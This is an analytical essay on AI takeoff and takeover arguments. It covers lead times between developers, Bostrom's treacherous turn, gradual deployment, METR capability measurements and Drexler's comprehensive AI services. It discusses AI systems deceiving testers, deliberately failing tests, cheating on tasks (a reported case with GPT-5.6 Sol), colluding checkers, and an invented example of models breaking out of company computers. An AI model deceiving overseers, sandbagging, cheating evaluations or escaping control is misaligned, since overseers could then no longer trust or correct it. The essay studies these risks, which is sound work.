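In *What are reasonable AI fears* (2023), Hanson restated his position that three things are rare: very uneven advances, technologies that improve abilities across the board, and powerful technologies that one project keeps secret for long. A reader objected that the first two look correlated, because a system able to improve itself would bring both. If so, multiplying the three separate probabilities would understate the chance of all three occurring together. For example, three independent events with a probability of one in ten each happen together once in a thousand cases, but if two of them always occur together, the figure is one in a hundred.

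### How far apart the developers are

AI development has no single clear leader. In December 2026 the strongest public models come from three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The best models that anyone can download are Chinese and some months behind.

That is a shorter lag than forecasters expected in 2025. According to *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, downloadable models were then a year or two behind the leading companies, and the forecast assumed that this lag would persist and that the intelligence explosion would also last a year or two. When the leading companies' systems passed the human level, downloadable models would be only somewhat better than the best systems of 2025, and so too weak to check a superintelligence. With a lag of months and a takeoff of the same length, the followers would be well into their own takeoff before the leader finished.

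A lag of some months is similar to the shorter lags in Bostrom's historical cases, closer to the one for the first satellites than to the one for the atomic bomb. It satisfies his condition if the last stretch of takeoff takes a few weeks, but not if it takes a year. For the three American companies, even a figure in months would be hard to interpret, because two models can score within a point of each other on a test where both get nearly everything right and still differ greatly on harder work. One company's model may also be better at programming but worse at science.

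Public comparisons can also miss part of a lead, since the leading companies have stronger models that they have not released. The missing part is how much longer the leader holds its models back than its rivals do. Suppose the public gap is six months, the leader keeps a finished model private for four months, and the follower publishes after one. The real gap is then nine months. If both waited four months, the real gap would be six months, the same as the public one. Secrecy also takes away the follower's best source of ideas, because the follower cannot train on the answers of a model it cannot use.

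Companies normally release their models because holding them back costs money. *My Takeaways From AI 2027* predicts that this will change during an intelligence explosion, because companies would rather spend their resources on getting further ahead than on new products. If so, comparing public models will be least informative during an intelligence explosion, when the gaps between companies matter most. A rival might see no public progress for months and be unable to tell whether the leader had stalled or was pulling away.

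### What automated research does to a lead

AI now writes most of the leading companies' code and does a growing share of their research. In Bostrom's terms, O(system), the system's contribution to its own improvement, is no longer close to zero, although outside effort still matters a lot.

The forecast behind *My Takeaways From AI 2027* depends on what happens as this share rises. By the essay's estimate, about half of AI progress since 2020 came from better algorithms and the rest from more computing power. If automated researchers made algorithms improve ten times as fast while computing power stayed fixed, overall progress would be about five times as fast. This speedup would not require new factories, so slow construction and regulation could not hold it back.

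The usual reply is that research needs experiments and experiments need computers, so a million automated researchers who share one data centre will spend much of their time waiting. The forecasters answered that smarter or faster researchers can get more from the same machines, and that the small gains compound. They also asked AI researchers how much faster their work would go with many AI helpers and no extra computing power, and most said somewhat faster. From this and other estimates they arrived at a takeoff of about a year. The survey answer is weak support for an explosion, so the forecast depends mostly on the compounding, and that depends once again on whether recalcitrance rises or falls.

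Even a constant speed-up can increase the advantage a lead gives. Suppose the leader is three months ahead when its research becomes five times as fast. In the three months before its rival reaches the same stage, the leader makes fifteen months of progress at the old pace. The rival then speeds up too and remains three months behind, but that gap now represents five times as much progress. A three-month lead that once gave only a commercial advantage could now give a military one.

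If computing power is the bottleneck, however, a follower with more chips could overtake a leader with better ideas. A year is also long enough for rivals to do something other than research. *My Takeaways From AI 2027* imagines the United States on course to reach superintelligence three months before China. If China knew this in advance, it might consider bombing American data centres. The two countries might also make a deal. In either case, the race would not end as the two growth curves alone would suggest.

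### Whether a leader would use its advantage

The last step in Bostrom's argument is that a superintelligence with a decisive strategic advantage would probably take control. He tested this claim against the four years when only the United States had atomic bombs (pp. 87–89). Bertrand Russell and the mathematician John von Neumann were among those who favoured threatening or launching a first strike on the Soviet Union. In 1946 the American government instead proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put nuclear technology under an international agency. Stalin rejected the plan, and the United States did not use its monopoly to conquer other countries.

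One reason is that the advantage may not have been decisive. A participant in Grace's reading group pointed out that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing a huge part of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, so losing a few cities might not have crippled it. Bostrom wrote only that the United States may have had such an advantage or been in a position to get one.

He thought that people hold back for reasons that may not apply to a machine. Most people won't stake everything they own on a fifty-fifty chance of doubling it. Revolutions often disappoint those who start them, and conquest is expensive and cruel. Human conspirators also fear betrayal, since thirty-five members of a victorious group of sixty can push out the other twenty-five. A unified AI would have no such fear. It might accept risks that no government would, and a large enough technological lead could make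 victory nearly bloodless.

These are good reasons to worry about an AI that acts for itself, but they apply less well to one that obeys its project, because people then make the decision, with their usual caution and disagreements. A company with the best AI also doesn't necessarily control all the copies as a single force, since new technologies usually spread to many customers. Grace noted that copies of one system could outperform the rest of humanity without giving anyone a decisive advantage, if different customers controlled them.

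### Less than a decisive advantage

An AI could cause a catastrophe without gaining the decisive strategic advantage that Bostrom's route to a singleton requires. In *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”* (2018), Kaj Sotala defined a lower threshold, the major strategic advantage, as enough of an advantage to pose a catastrophic risk to society. An AI that acted too early might fail to take over the world and still kill hundreds of millions of people. For this reason, Sotala argued in *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* (2019) that a focus on complete domination may be unwise. Under the original definition, an AI that destroyed both civilisation and itself in one attack would never have had a decisive strategic advantage.

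Strong rivals could give an AI a reason to act sooner. In a race with one leader, a system that wants power does best to wait until nobody can stop it, but a system that expects a more powerful AI to take over may not have time. Sotala suggested that it might turn on its makers merely to gain some independence and stop the other system from taking over.

How capable an AI must be to cause a catastrophe also depends on the defenses it faces. A biological weapon that would devastate a country with poor disease surveillance might do little harm to one with good vaccines. The discussion of *Some conceptual highlights* on the forum LessWrong includes the extreme case, in which someone who can order the use of a nuclear power's arsenal can start a world war with no more than human intelligence. An AI that gained that authority could do the same, regardless of its developer's place in the race.

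## Gradual deployment and the claim that there is only one chance

Engineers usually test a new technology in the laboratory, try it on a small scale and then roll it out gradually, so that they can stop if something goes wrong. On pages 128 and 129 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argued that this would not work for a superintelligence, because a system that can plan may behave well only while doing so serves its goals. His claim that developers get only one chance depends largely on this argument. If trials of weaker systems could show how a stronger one will behave, developers would have many chances to learn before deploying the stronger one.

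### The treacherous turn

Suppose developers keep an AI in a closed test environment and plan to release it only if it behaves well. An AI that shares their goals will behave well, but so will an AI with quite different goals if it is clever enough to see that good behaviour gets it released. The second AI will reveal its goals only when people can no longer stop it. Bostrom called this a treacherous turn (pp. 116–119).

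Passing every test may be no evidence that a system is safe. Suppose the developers initially think their system is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and that a safe system passes every test. If an unsafe system has a 50% chance of failing each test, ten passes in a row reduce the chance that theirs is unsafe to about one in a thousand. But if an unsafe system would deliberately pass every test, the chance stays at one half no matter how many tests theirs passes.

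Tests of ability have the same weakness, since an AI could hide its progress by deliberately failing the harder ones. Bostrom also imagined an AI that lets its makers shut it down. If it expects them to give the next system similar goals, it might malfunction in a way that leads them to draw a false lesson and trust that system more.

Bostrom expected years of real experience to mislead people too. In his scenario, driverless vehicles and military robots have accidents, the accidents become rarer as the systems improve, and everyone concludes that smarter AI is safer. That is true of weak systems, whose accidents come from incompetence, but their improving record is little evidence of how a system competent enough to choose when to do harm would behave.

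The AI need not be hiding anything at the start. Bostrom's example is a system whose final goal is to make its sponsor happy. While it is weak, it can do this only by giving helpful answers and earning money. Later it works out that putting electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain would work better. Developers who examined the weak system would correctly find no hostile plan, which makes this case harder to guard against than deceit.

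Something like a treacherous turn can also happen without any planning. *Treacherous turns in the wild* (Muehlhauser 2021) describes an experiment with digital organisms, programs that copy themselves and evolve inside a computer. When researchers tested how fast the organisms replicated, the organisms evolved to "play dead" during the test and sped up afterwards. So a clean record can be misleading even for very simple systems. But these organisms were harmless, and people discovered the behaviour. If deceptive behaviour tends to appear first in weak systems, developers can study it before it becomes dangerous.

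Bostrom's definition also has the AI form a singleton when it strikes. If strong rivals push an AI into acting early, as Sotala suggested they might, a failed attempt would give people a warning, though it might also do great harm.

### The case for learning from each release

Gradual deployment means releasing a series of systems, each somewhat stronger than the last, and learning from each how to make the next one safe. OpenAI wrote in a 2023 plan that it had to deploy less powerful versions of its technology to minimise "one shot to get it right" scenarios. Bostrom wanted a solution ready for the first superintelligent system, while OpenAI hoped never to move straight to a system much stronger than those it had already learned from.

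In *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it used to think of artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a discontinuous moment, when AI would go from solving toy problems to changing the world. If that were right, people could only practise for that moment, by treating today's systems with more caution than their power seems to require. OpenAI now sees the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. On this view, "deployment aids rather than opposes safety", because developers learn how to make the next system safe by using the current one.

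In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) rely on a similar but more precise assumption, "approximate continuity". They assume that general capabilities will not make large jumps as long as inputs such as computing power and research effort increase fairly gradually. A single step from chatbots to a system that makes all human economic activity obsolete would violate this assumption. If the assumption holds, developers can test their methods as they go and plan only for the capabilities that the next few increases in scale might bring. They leave new risks from superintelligence to future work.

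The DeepMind researchers put no limit on how fast AI could progress in calendar time. Their assumption would hold equally well whether ten doublings of research effort took ten years or ten weeks. They consider a runaway feedback loop in automated research plausible. People would then have very little time to notice a problem, so the researchers expect AI may have to take over more of the safety work.

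In 2018, Paul Christiano proposed measuring takeoff speed by economic growth. He called a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year. At 3% a year, roughly the recent rate, doubling takes more than two decades. A takeoff that Christiano calls slow would therefore involve growth far faster than the recent rate, and might last only a few years, which Bostrom would call moderate.

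Christiano argued that people usually build a worse version of something before a good one, and that a worse version of AGI would already be very useful. He concluded that weaker systems would transform the world before any system could take it over. He counted nuclear weapons as the biggest exception. He thought the best argument against his view was that a modest difference between chimpanzee and human brains made an enormous difference to what each species could achieve. He replied that evolution never selected chimpanzees for their ability to do science, whereas developers will try to make every AI system useful.

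*A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* argues that world output could nevertheless give little warning, because AI may develop steadily without having a large effect on the economy until just before it transforms it. Suppose AI accounts for 1% of world output and quadruples every year, while the rest of the economy grows by 3% a year. Starting from 100, total output reaches 106, 121, 172 and then 367 in successive years. It more than doubles in the fourth year, without having doubled over any earlier four-year period. This is a fast takeoff by Christiano's definition, although the AI part of the economy grew at the same rate throughout.

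### Continuous progress can be fast and treacherous

The case for gradual deployment combines three claims: that each system is only somewhat more capable than the last, that people have time to react, and that what they learn from one system still holds for the next. In most industries these claims are true together, so it is easy to establish one and assume the other two.

*Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, a post on Astral Codex Ten, compares AI progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but steep. The post discusses a model by the researcher Tom Davidson, who predicted that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of all jobs, weighted by economic value, to 100%. Significantly superhuman systems would follow within another year.

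Even continuous progress can leave people no time to react and teach them the wrong lesson. In an invented example, a company trains eleven models in a row, and each makes a quarter fewer mistakes than the one before. To break out of the company's computers, a model has to get twenty consecutive steps right.

| Model | Chance of a mistake at each step | Chance of getting all twenty steps right |
|---|---|---|
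| 1 | 20% | 1% |
| 3 | 11% | 9% |
| 6 | 4.7% | 38% |
| 7 | 3.6% | 48% |
| 8 | 2.7% | 58% |
| 11 | 1.1% | 80% |

Suppose that in a series of ten models, each model's chance of breaking out if it tries is at most about eleven percentage points higher than its predecessor's, so progress is continuous. If automated researchers produce a new model every week, the whole series takes ten weeks. Suppose also that all the models want to break out, but that a model tries only when it is more likely to succeed than to fail. Models 1 to 7 then never try, so they have perfect safety records, but model 8 tries and probably gets out.

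Slowing down to one model a year would give the company seven years to look for the problem, but the perfect records would be just as misleading. The company needs evidence that doesn't depend on what the models choose to do. It could measure their accuracy on harmless twenty-step tasks and use the trend to predict that model 8 would be the first with better than even odds of success. Continuity makes that forecast possible, provided the models don't fail the harmless tasks on purpose.

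Now suppose the models are impatient or overrate themselves, and try even though they will probably fail. If model 3 tries, the company catches it about nine times in ten and discovers the problem while it is still small. This is the best argument for gradual deployment, but it depends on weak systems with bad goals acting on them clumsily rather than waiting. Either way, some model will be the first that could succeed, and developers can't fully test that situation in advance.

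### Replies to OpenAI

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group long concerned that superintelligence could kill everyone, published *A response to OpenAI's “How we think about safety and alignment”* in March 2025 as one writer's own view. The writer pointed out that forecasters call progress continuous when it follows the trend in past data, even if it is fast. OpenAI's own statement predicts that the world after AGI will probably differ more from today's world than today's does from the 1500s, and that the transformation will start within a few years, but being able to predict such a change does not make it safe.

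The writer also objected to OpenAI's principle of learning from deployment "rather than just theoretical principles". If an experiment may kill everybody, uncertainty about the result is a reason to wait. OpenAI had also said in 2023 that its alignment methods depended on human supervision and would not scale to systems much smarter than people. If so, the lessons of gradual deployment should stop holding once systems reach that level, because supervisors can no longer tell good work from bad.

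OpenAI answers that smarter AI can help align the next generation, though it concedes that this is "not yet proven". The MIRI writer replied that nobody knows how capable a system must be to solve alignment, how capable it must be to cause a catastrophe, or how far apart the two levels are. Developers get a period in which they can use AI for alignment and correct their mistakes if it becomes useful for this well before it becomes dangerous, but not if the order is reversed. The writer concluded that a company that expects to build something so dangerous should have to show that it is safe.

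OpenAI's statement is more cautious than its best-known line suggests. The company warned against assuming "alignment by default" and wrote that insights from earlier models are useful but not definitive for later ones. If risks became unacceptable, it might restrict a model to trusted users, or release technologies the AI had developed instead of the AI itself. This leaves open how anyone would recognise in time that the risks had become unacceptable.

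In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepted gradual deployment for the models of the day but expected phase changes, points between one model and the next at which existing precautions stop working or no longer match the threat. He thought several releases since GPT-2 might already have been small phase changes, including GPT-4 and o1, OpenAI's early reasoning model. He also expected safety methods to fail at the same time as the damage they were meant to prevent increased, because new capabilities are likely to cause both.

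One of his examples is removing the last person from a process. If AI does nine tenths of a job instantly and a human does the remaining tenth, the job can go at most ten times as fast. Once AI can do the last tenth too, that limit disappears. The final improvement in ability may be no larger than the ones before it, but it speeds up the work far more.

Mowshowitz's phase changes are compatible with DeepMind's approximate continuity, because the latter concerns general capabilities and a particular safeguard could still fail suddenly. Mowshowitz thinks releasing models step by step is worthwhile only if companies also use what they learn to decide when to stop. In the example of the eleven models, the company should use its measurements to decide whether to train model 8 at all.

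### What the release of GPT-2 showed

In its 2025 statement, OpenAI gave its release of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, as an example of the old way of thinking, in which expecting one discontinuous moment led to outsized caution. Nolan (2025) reports in *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* that the company at first withheld the full model for fear of misuse and gave a few news outlets access to a demonstration. Critics called the danger exaggerated, and some suspected a publicity stunt. OpenAI later released a partial version and, months afterwards, the whole model.

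Miles Brundage, who worked on the release and later led OpenAI's policy research, disputed this account. He said that none of the caution was based on a belief that AGI would arrive suddenly. OpenAI had already deployed the model gradually, releasing it in steps and sharing what it learned at each one. Brundage feared that the new account would create a burden of proof under which a company keeps releasing models unless somebody has overwhelming evidence of imminent danger.

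Mowshowitz has the stronger argument about the purpose of such a release, which is to test the worry while the model can still be turned off. The feared wave of misuse did not come, but nobody could have known that beforehand. Critics demanded that the full model be published at once. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but it can't recall copies that people have downloaded. Publishing a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, therefore leaves only one chance to get the decision right, even when the model is weak.

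GPT-2 is poor evidence about dangerous systems, though. The staged release of a harmless model shows that caution delays release by a few months, but not that the same procedure would catch a dangerous model. A model capable of a treacherous turn might behave well while it has a thousand users and cause harm only once it has a million.

Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when companies release models very often and change little each time. He doubted that OpenAI's releases would fit that description. In the example, if a company released only models 1, 6 and 11, the public would see the chance of breaking out jump from 1% to 38% and then to 80%, even though progress inside the company was continuous.

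### The pace in 2026

AI progress in 2026 was fast enough to challenge the case for gradual deployment. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 in March, people could solve all its environments, but the leading models scored under 1%. In November, according to Mowshowitz, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra reached 70.3% on the standard setup and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 reached 79%.

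That rise does not prove a sudden jump in underlying ability, because a task that needs many correct steps can go from nearly impossible to fairly easy while accuracy at each step improves smoothly, as in the table above. But a developer who judged in March that models could not do this kind of reasoning would have been badly wrong eight months later. GPT-6.2 Astra also scored 100% with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. The software around a model can therefore greatly increase what it can do, and someone may write better software after the developer has finished its safety tests.

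Another measure is the length of the tasks that AI can complete. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has people do a set of software tasks and records how long they take. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length at which the model is expected to succeed half the time. In January 2026 the top model, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of 5 hours and 20 minutes, according to *METR have released Time Horizons 1.1*. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by November, models such as GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length was doubling every 3.6 months.

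An increase from 5 hours 20 minutes to 40 hours is just under three doublings. At one doubling every 3.6 months, that would take ten and a half months, which is close to the time that passed, although METR changed its tasks in between. The growth looks continuous, but it was faster than the older trend. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR researcher calculated that the 2019–2025 trend implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours at the end of 2026. Anyone who planned safety work around that trend would have had less time than they expected.

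Each doubling of the time horizon may not represent an equal gain in ability, however. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Tasks that take people 2 minutes were almost as difficult for AI as tasks that take them 30, while outside that range difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of human time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Part of the early growth in time horizons required little gain in ability, but this does not account for the recent growth, which is well above 30 minutes.

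The models' behaviour has also begun to distort the measurements. In June 2026 METR could not give a reliable figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated on tasks. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* puts the figure at about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 hours if METR leaves out the runs with cheating, and more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success. The figure is also uncertain because only 5 of the 228 tasks took people 16 hours or more.

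Cheating that evaluators notice is the opposite of a treacherous turn, and the kind of early failure supporters of gradual deployment hope for. But the forecast in the eleven-model example needed an accurate measure of ability. In this case, the highest estimate of ability is more than twenty times the lowest, and the difference comes entirely from how evaluators treat the cheating.

METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added open-ended tasks. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Training works best where a computer can check the answer, as in programming and mathematics.

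Under the plan to let AI do the safety work, models would have to decide whether a test would expose a deceptive model. That takes judgement, whereas writing the code to train a more capable model is much closer to what models already do well. If that gap persists, automation will speed up the development of new models more than it speeds up the work of checking them.

The first part of this is already happening. METR studied how much AI was accelerating research at Anthropic in October 2026. According to the summary of its results in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the increase. DeepMind's assumption can still hold, because research effort and progress both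 increased. But at twice the speed, a company that once had six months to study each model before the next one arrived would have three.

Further acceleration is not certain. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, took METR's findings as strong evidence that AI will soon fully automate AI research, and as moderate evidence that progress will then keep speeding up until superintelligence. He reasoned that a doubling of speed without a shortage of computing power rules out the most sceptical views, but a shortage could still appear later.

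### Learning from another company's mistakes

In Bostrom's scenario, a single project has to get the first superintelligent system right. When many companies are developing AI, each will at some point have its first model that could do serious harm. Suppose five companies each have an independent 95% chance of handling that model safely. The chance that all five succeed is only 77%. If the first company's experience raised the others' chances to 99%, the figure would be 91%. Companies therefore have to share lessons with each other as well as apply them from one model to the next, and the first company has to still be able to share its lessons after handling its own dangerous model.

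Competition makes it harder for developers to share evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. This is a sensible precaution if the worry is a race, but it also prevents rivals and the public from checking much of the evidence on how fast AI is accelerating its own development.

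Releasing a model has a similar drawback. Mowshowitz pointed out that ChatGPT's release mainly set off a rush of interest and spending across the field and brought OpenAI far more money and attention. OpenAI may have learned a good deal about safety from its users, but it also gave its competitors a reason to hurry.

Some lessons are easier to share than others because they reveal little about how to build a stronger system. For example, developers who learn that a model cheats on long programming tasks know what to look for in their own models. Outside evaluators can publish such findings without waiting for the company, as METR did with GPT-5.6 Sol. Each developer still has to find out whether its own model has the fault, take the time to correct it, and make sure that it has not merely trained the model to cheat where nobody is looking.

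## Comprehensive AI services and the claim that superintelligence is one agent

Each of the eleven models in the earlier example was an agent with the goal of breaking out of the company's computers. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argued that people could get superhuman ability without building such an agent. Many AI systems, each doing a limited job, could together do anything a single superintelligence could. He called this arrangement comprehensive AI services.

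Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, wrote the report at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where Bostrom also worked. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo (2019) saw a parallel between Drexler's views on nanotechnology and AI. Drexler favoured precise manufacturing over tiny machines that copy themselves, just as he favoured an AI industry that keeps improving its products over a machine that keeps improving itself.

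### How services could add up to general intelligence

A service is a task that a system performs for a client, which may be a person or another program. It delivers a bounded result with bounded resources in a bounded time (p. 32). Drexler's main example is translation (p. 21). A superhuman translator might need to know a lot about psychology, history and chemistry, but its job ends once it has turned one text into another. Nothing that happens afterwards affects how well it did, so it has no reason to gather resources or resist being switched off.

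Drexler supported this with Bostrom's own orthogonality thesis, which implies that a very intelligent system can have a very small goal (p. 52). Power is useful to a system only if its goal extends far enough into the world and the future.

The rest of his argument has five steps:

- AI development consists of many tasks, such as designing training methods, writing benchmarks, designing chips and testing. None of them requires a system that can do everything (p. 35).
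- If AI can gradually automate human tasks, it can gradually automate these too (p. 18).
- Each improvement then makes the next one quicker. This feedback runs through the whole process of development, so no system has to rewrite itself.
- Developing a new service is itself a service. A collection that includes it can take on an unfamiliar task by first building a system for it, so the collection has general intelligence even if none of its members does (p. 41).
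- Someone could use these services to build an agent with broad goals, but the agent would be an optional product of AI development, and development could go on without it (p. 35).

Drexler therefore did not dispute the idea of an intelligence explosion. He wrote that automated development could reach a pace with "no obvious limits" (p. 36). In Bostrom's equation, the contribution of all AI systems to AI technology replaces the single system's contribution to its own improvement, and growth can be just as fast.

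Drexler thought the older picture of superintelligence as a single agent confused learning with competence (pp. 37–39). Suppose a drug stopped a brilliant engineer from forming long-term memories. She could still solve a problem today, though she would learn nothing from it. People normally have both abilities together, but software developers routinely separate them. They can release a fixed version of a system, collect data from every copy and use that data to train the next version. A fleet of self-driving cars might supply millions of miles of experience a day without any car changing itself on the road.

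### Designing a drug with separate services

Drexler discussed a worry raised by Nate Soares of MIRI that a superintelligence told to cure cancer might do things such as steal resources, build robotic laboratories at the expense of the biosphere and kidnap people for experiments (p. 132). Drexler answered that medical research consists of very different activities, and that he could hardly imagine developers handing all of it to one system as a single task.

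His plan for automated engineering (pp. 124–126) can be adapted to drug design. Suppose a company wants a drug that blocks a certain protein in a tumour:

- A conversation service asks the staff what they need and writes a specification. The drug must block the protein, spare the liver and be cheap to make.
- A search service gets six hours of computing time and proposes 10,000 molecules.
- A modelling service predicts what each molecule would do in the body and keeps the best 50.
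- A testing service plans laboratory experiments on those 50, and the staff approve the plan before anyone carries it out.
- A review service looks for dangers that the others have missed and scores a point for every real fault it finds.
- Doctors and regulators decide whether to try the drug on patients.

The search service cannot kidnap anyone, because it only receives a specification and some chemical data, returns a list of molecules, and keeps no memory of the job. In Bostrom's terms, its developers have boxed and stunted it. The usual objection to those methods, which Grace raised in 2014, is that a restricted system will lose to an unrestricted one. But finding molecules doesn't require access to a bank account, so these restrictions put the company at little disadvantage.

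Drexler went further and argued that strong optimization would remove unneeded abilities. A race car can't carry a busload of passengers, because its designers leave out anything that doesn't add speed. Similarly, he wrote, an efficient translation system "will never plan a vehicle path" (p. 60). This holds only if developers try to minimize computing power and side effects, which he thought was natural for a service.

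The services can also check one another. Suppose the modelling service and the reviewer each pass 10% of dangerous molecules. Only 1% get past both if their mistakes are independent, but 10% do if both miss the same molecules. Drexler wanted the checkers to be diverse and independent for this reason, and also to make it hard for them to collude (p. 77).

So even if the search service wanted to poison people, a poison would still have to get through the modelling, the laboratory tests, the review and the regulator. By contrast, a single agent in charge of the whole project could write a specification that suited its own goals and then approve its own results.

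A service that gives advice is harder to limit, because persuading people may be the easiest way for it to get results. Drexler proposed judging advice by what happens if the client follows it (p. 122). Suppose a plan is worth 10 if the client carries it out and nothing if not. An honest description persuades 50% of clients, and an exaggerated one persuades 90%. If developers reward the adviser for actual results, the honest description scores 5 on average and the exaggerated one scores 9. If they reward it for the plan's value assuming the client carries it out, both score 10, so the adviser gains nothing by exaggerating. Drexler conceded that competition could bring the problem back, since developers will want advisers whose advice customers like (p. 123).

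Drexler expected people to keep the most important decisions for themselves (pp. 129–131). Missile defence may require decisions faster than a human can make them, but strategy rarely does. A system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options, and a leader who is short of time could choose one of those.

### Whether one agent would do better

Ngo thought it plausible that services would replace people in most intellectual jobs well before a single system could do all of them, but he doubted that services would stay ahead. He argued that more powerful services are harder to make safe, while weaker ones are harder to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

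His example was the essay he was writing. He had to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, drawn from conversations, reading and general knowledge, and writing the essay kept changing that impression. He couldn't see how one service could understand the ideas while another wrote the essay. Drug design may be similar, since a chemist who sees a surprising test result might change the next test, the search and the specification all at once.

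A company could let its services exchange any information that helps them, in a form they learn themselves. People might then no longer understand these exchanges, and the boundaries between services would no longer show what each one is doing. Ngo pointed out that if a service didn't have to perform a known task, each lobe of the human brain would count as a service.

Rohin Shah, later the first author of the DeepMind paper on approximate continuity, summarized Drexler's report in 2019 under the same title, *Reframing Superintelligence*. He drew a similar lesson from the history of deep learning. In computer vision and language processing, researchers had divided the work into stages by hand, but they got better results when they trained one network on the whole task, from input to final output. Shah expected services to come first, because structured systems need less computing power, but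 he expected integrated systems to overtake them later at most tasks.

Drexler replied in emails that Shah published in part. He thought integrated agents seem simpler and more flexible only because their workings are hidden. An agent that designs drugs still has to search, model and test, and putting those functions inside one opaque system adds the work of joining them together. This is a good answer to the claim that an agent would be simpler to build, but a weaker one to Ngo and Shah's argument that training may discover a better way to organise the work than people can design.

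The writer Gwern Branwen had a different reason to expect agents to win. As Shah remembered the argument, an agent can optimise things that a tool cannot, including its own thinking. Shah replied that under Drexler's model some services improve the thinking of others, so the collection of services would get that benefit too. He still agreed with Branwen that agents would win, because he expected large gains from removing the boundaries between services.

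Shah also separated two questions: whether future systems will be modular and transparent or integrated and opaque, and whether an integrated system will pursue long-term goals. He disagreed with Drexler about the first but thought Drexler might be right about the second, since developers may train even an opaque system for a bounded task. He still worried that training might produce a system containing a search process with its own goals.

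### Misuse and assembly

Bounded services do whatever their users ask. In the drug example, someone could keep the whole chain and change one line of the specification to search for molecules that destroy the liver. Every service would still do its task correctly. Drexler himself expected AI services to strengthen criminals and hostile states, upset labour markets and military balances, and produce entertainment that harms people who enjoy it (pp. 81–84).

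He also wrote that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents, and that people would probably build general agents unless somebody prevented it (p. 78). He hoped superhuman services would come first, because the world could then use them to build strong defences, and an agent that arrived later would face opponents of similar ability (p. 137).

In the discussion of Shah's summary, the computer engineer Wei Dai asked why there would be time for these preparations, since someone could connect a service that makes plans to one that carries them out, and connect both to the internet. Drexler expected a delay because he thought general agents would need conceptual breakthroughs, while services would grow out of existing methods (p. 77). Dai couldn't see why connecting the parts would be so hard. Shah suggested that long-term planning might be one of the last services to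 be developed. Dai found that plausible but noted that Drexler hadn't argued for it.

Dai raised another difficulty with planning. A planning service asked how to cure cancer might work for an hour, deliver a plan and stop, all within its bounds, but the plan could still involve deceiving everyone who could object to it. Shah thought this would be easier to deal with than a deceptive agent, because people can examine a plan before they carry it out. That helps only if they take the time to examine it and can understand it.

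Companies may have a strong incentive to remove people from decisions. Ngo imagined a company whose chief executive can no longer improve on one AI's strategic advice or on how another carries it out. The company then has no reason to keep paying the executive. Once it has removed the people, its AI services form a single system that makes decisions and acts on them, perhaps with the unbounded goal of maximising shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agreed that this was dangerous and considered it more relevant than other threats.

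The protective services may also come too late. Dai worried that the services that matter most for safety, such as one that can foresee the harm a new technology will do, may be among the last to appear because they need broad understanding. By then many people would have the simpler services, which would be hard to restrict. METR found in 2026 that AI is much better at tasks a computer can check than at open-ended judgement, which suggests that Dai was right about the order.

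Ngo doubted that safety researchers should move their attention from agents to services, even if services came first. If agents carried a 50% risk of catastrophe and services a 5% risk, cutting the risk from agents by a tenth would remove five percentage points, while cutting the risk from services by nine tenths would remove only four and a half. The comparison holds only if somebody eventually builds the agents, which Drexler also thought likely.

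### Drexler's reassessment after language models

OpenAI published its first paper on GPT-2 a month after Drexler's report came out. In 2023, after the release of GPT-4, Drexler reviewed his arguments. He thought his general picture of how people develop and organise AI still fitted the facts well, but he had imagined specialised systems for specialised services, and one language model could now translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions. He added that a general model is easy to adapt to a narrow role, so generality could help specialisation.

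He also conceded some points to his critics. He had argued that a general agent would have to be more complicated than a set of services, and a single model with so many abilities weakened that argument, though he didn't think it defeated it. General agents seemed easier to build than he had thought, and he expected people to develop them. Dangerous superintelligent agents, he wrote, might emerge fairly easily, and perhaps unavoidably. He thought language models had no goals of their own, but that a prompt could make one play an assistant with a small task or a schemer planning to conquer the world.

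Drexler still knew of no persuasive argument for building powerful unified agents. He expected the main threat to come from people using AI carelessly, maliciously or to gain power.

### General ability in a network of agents

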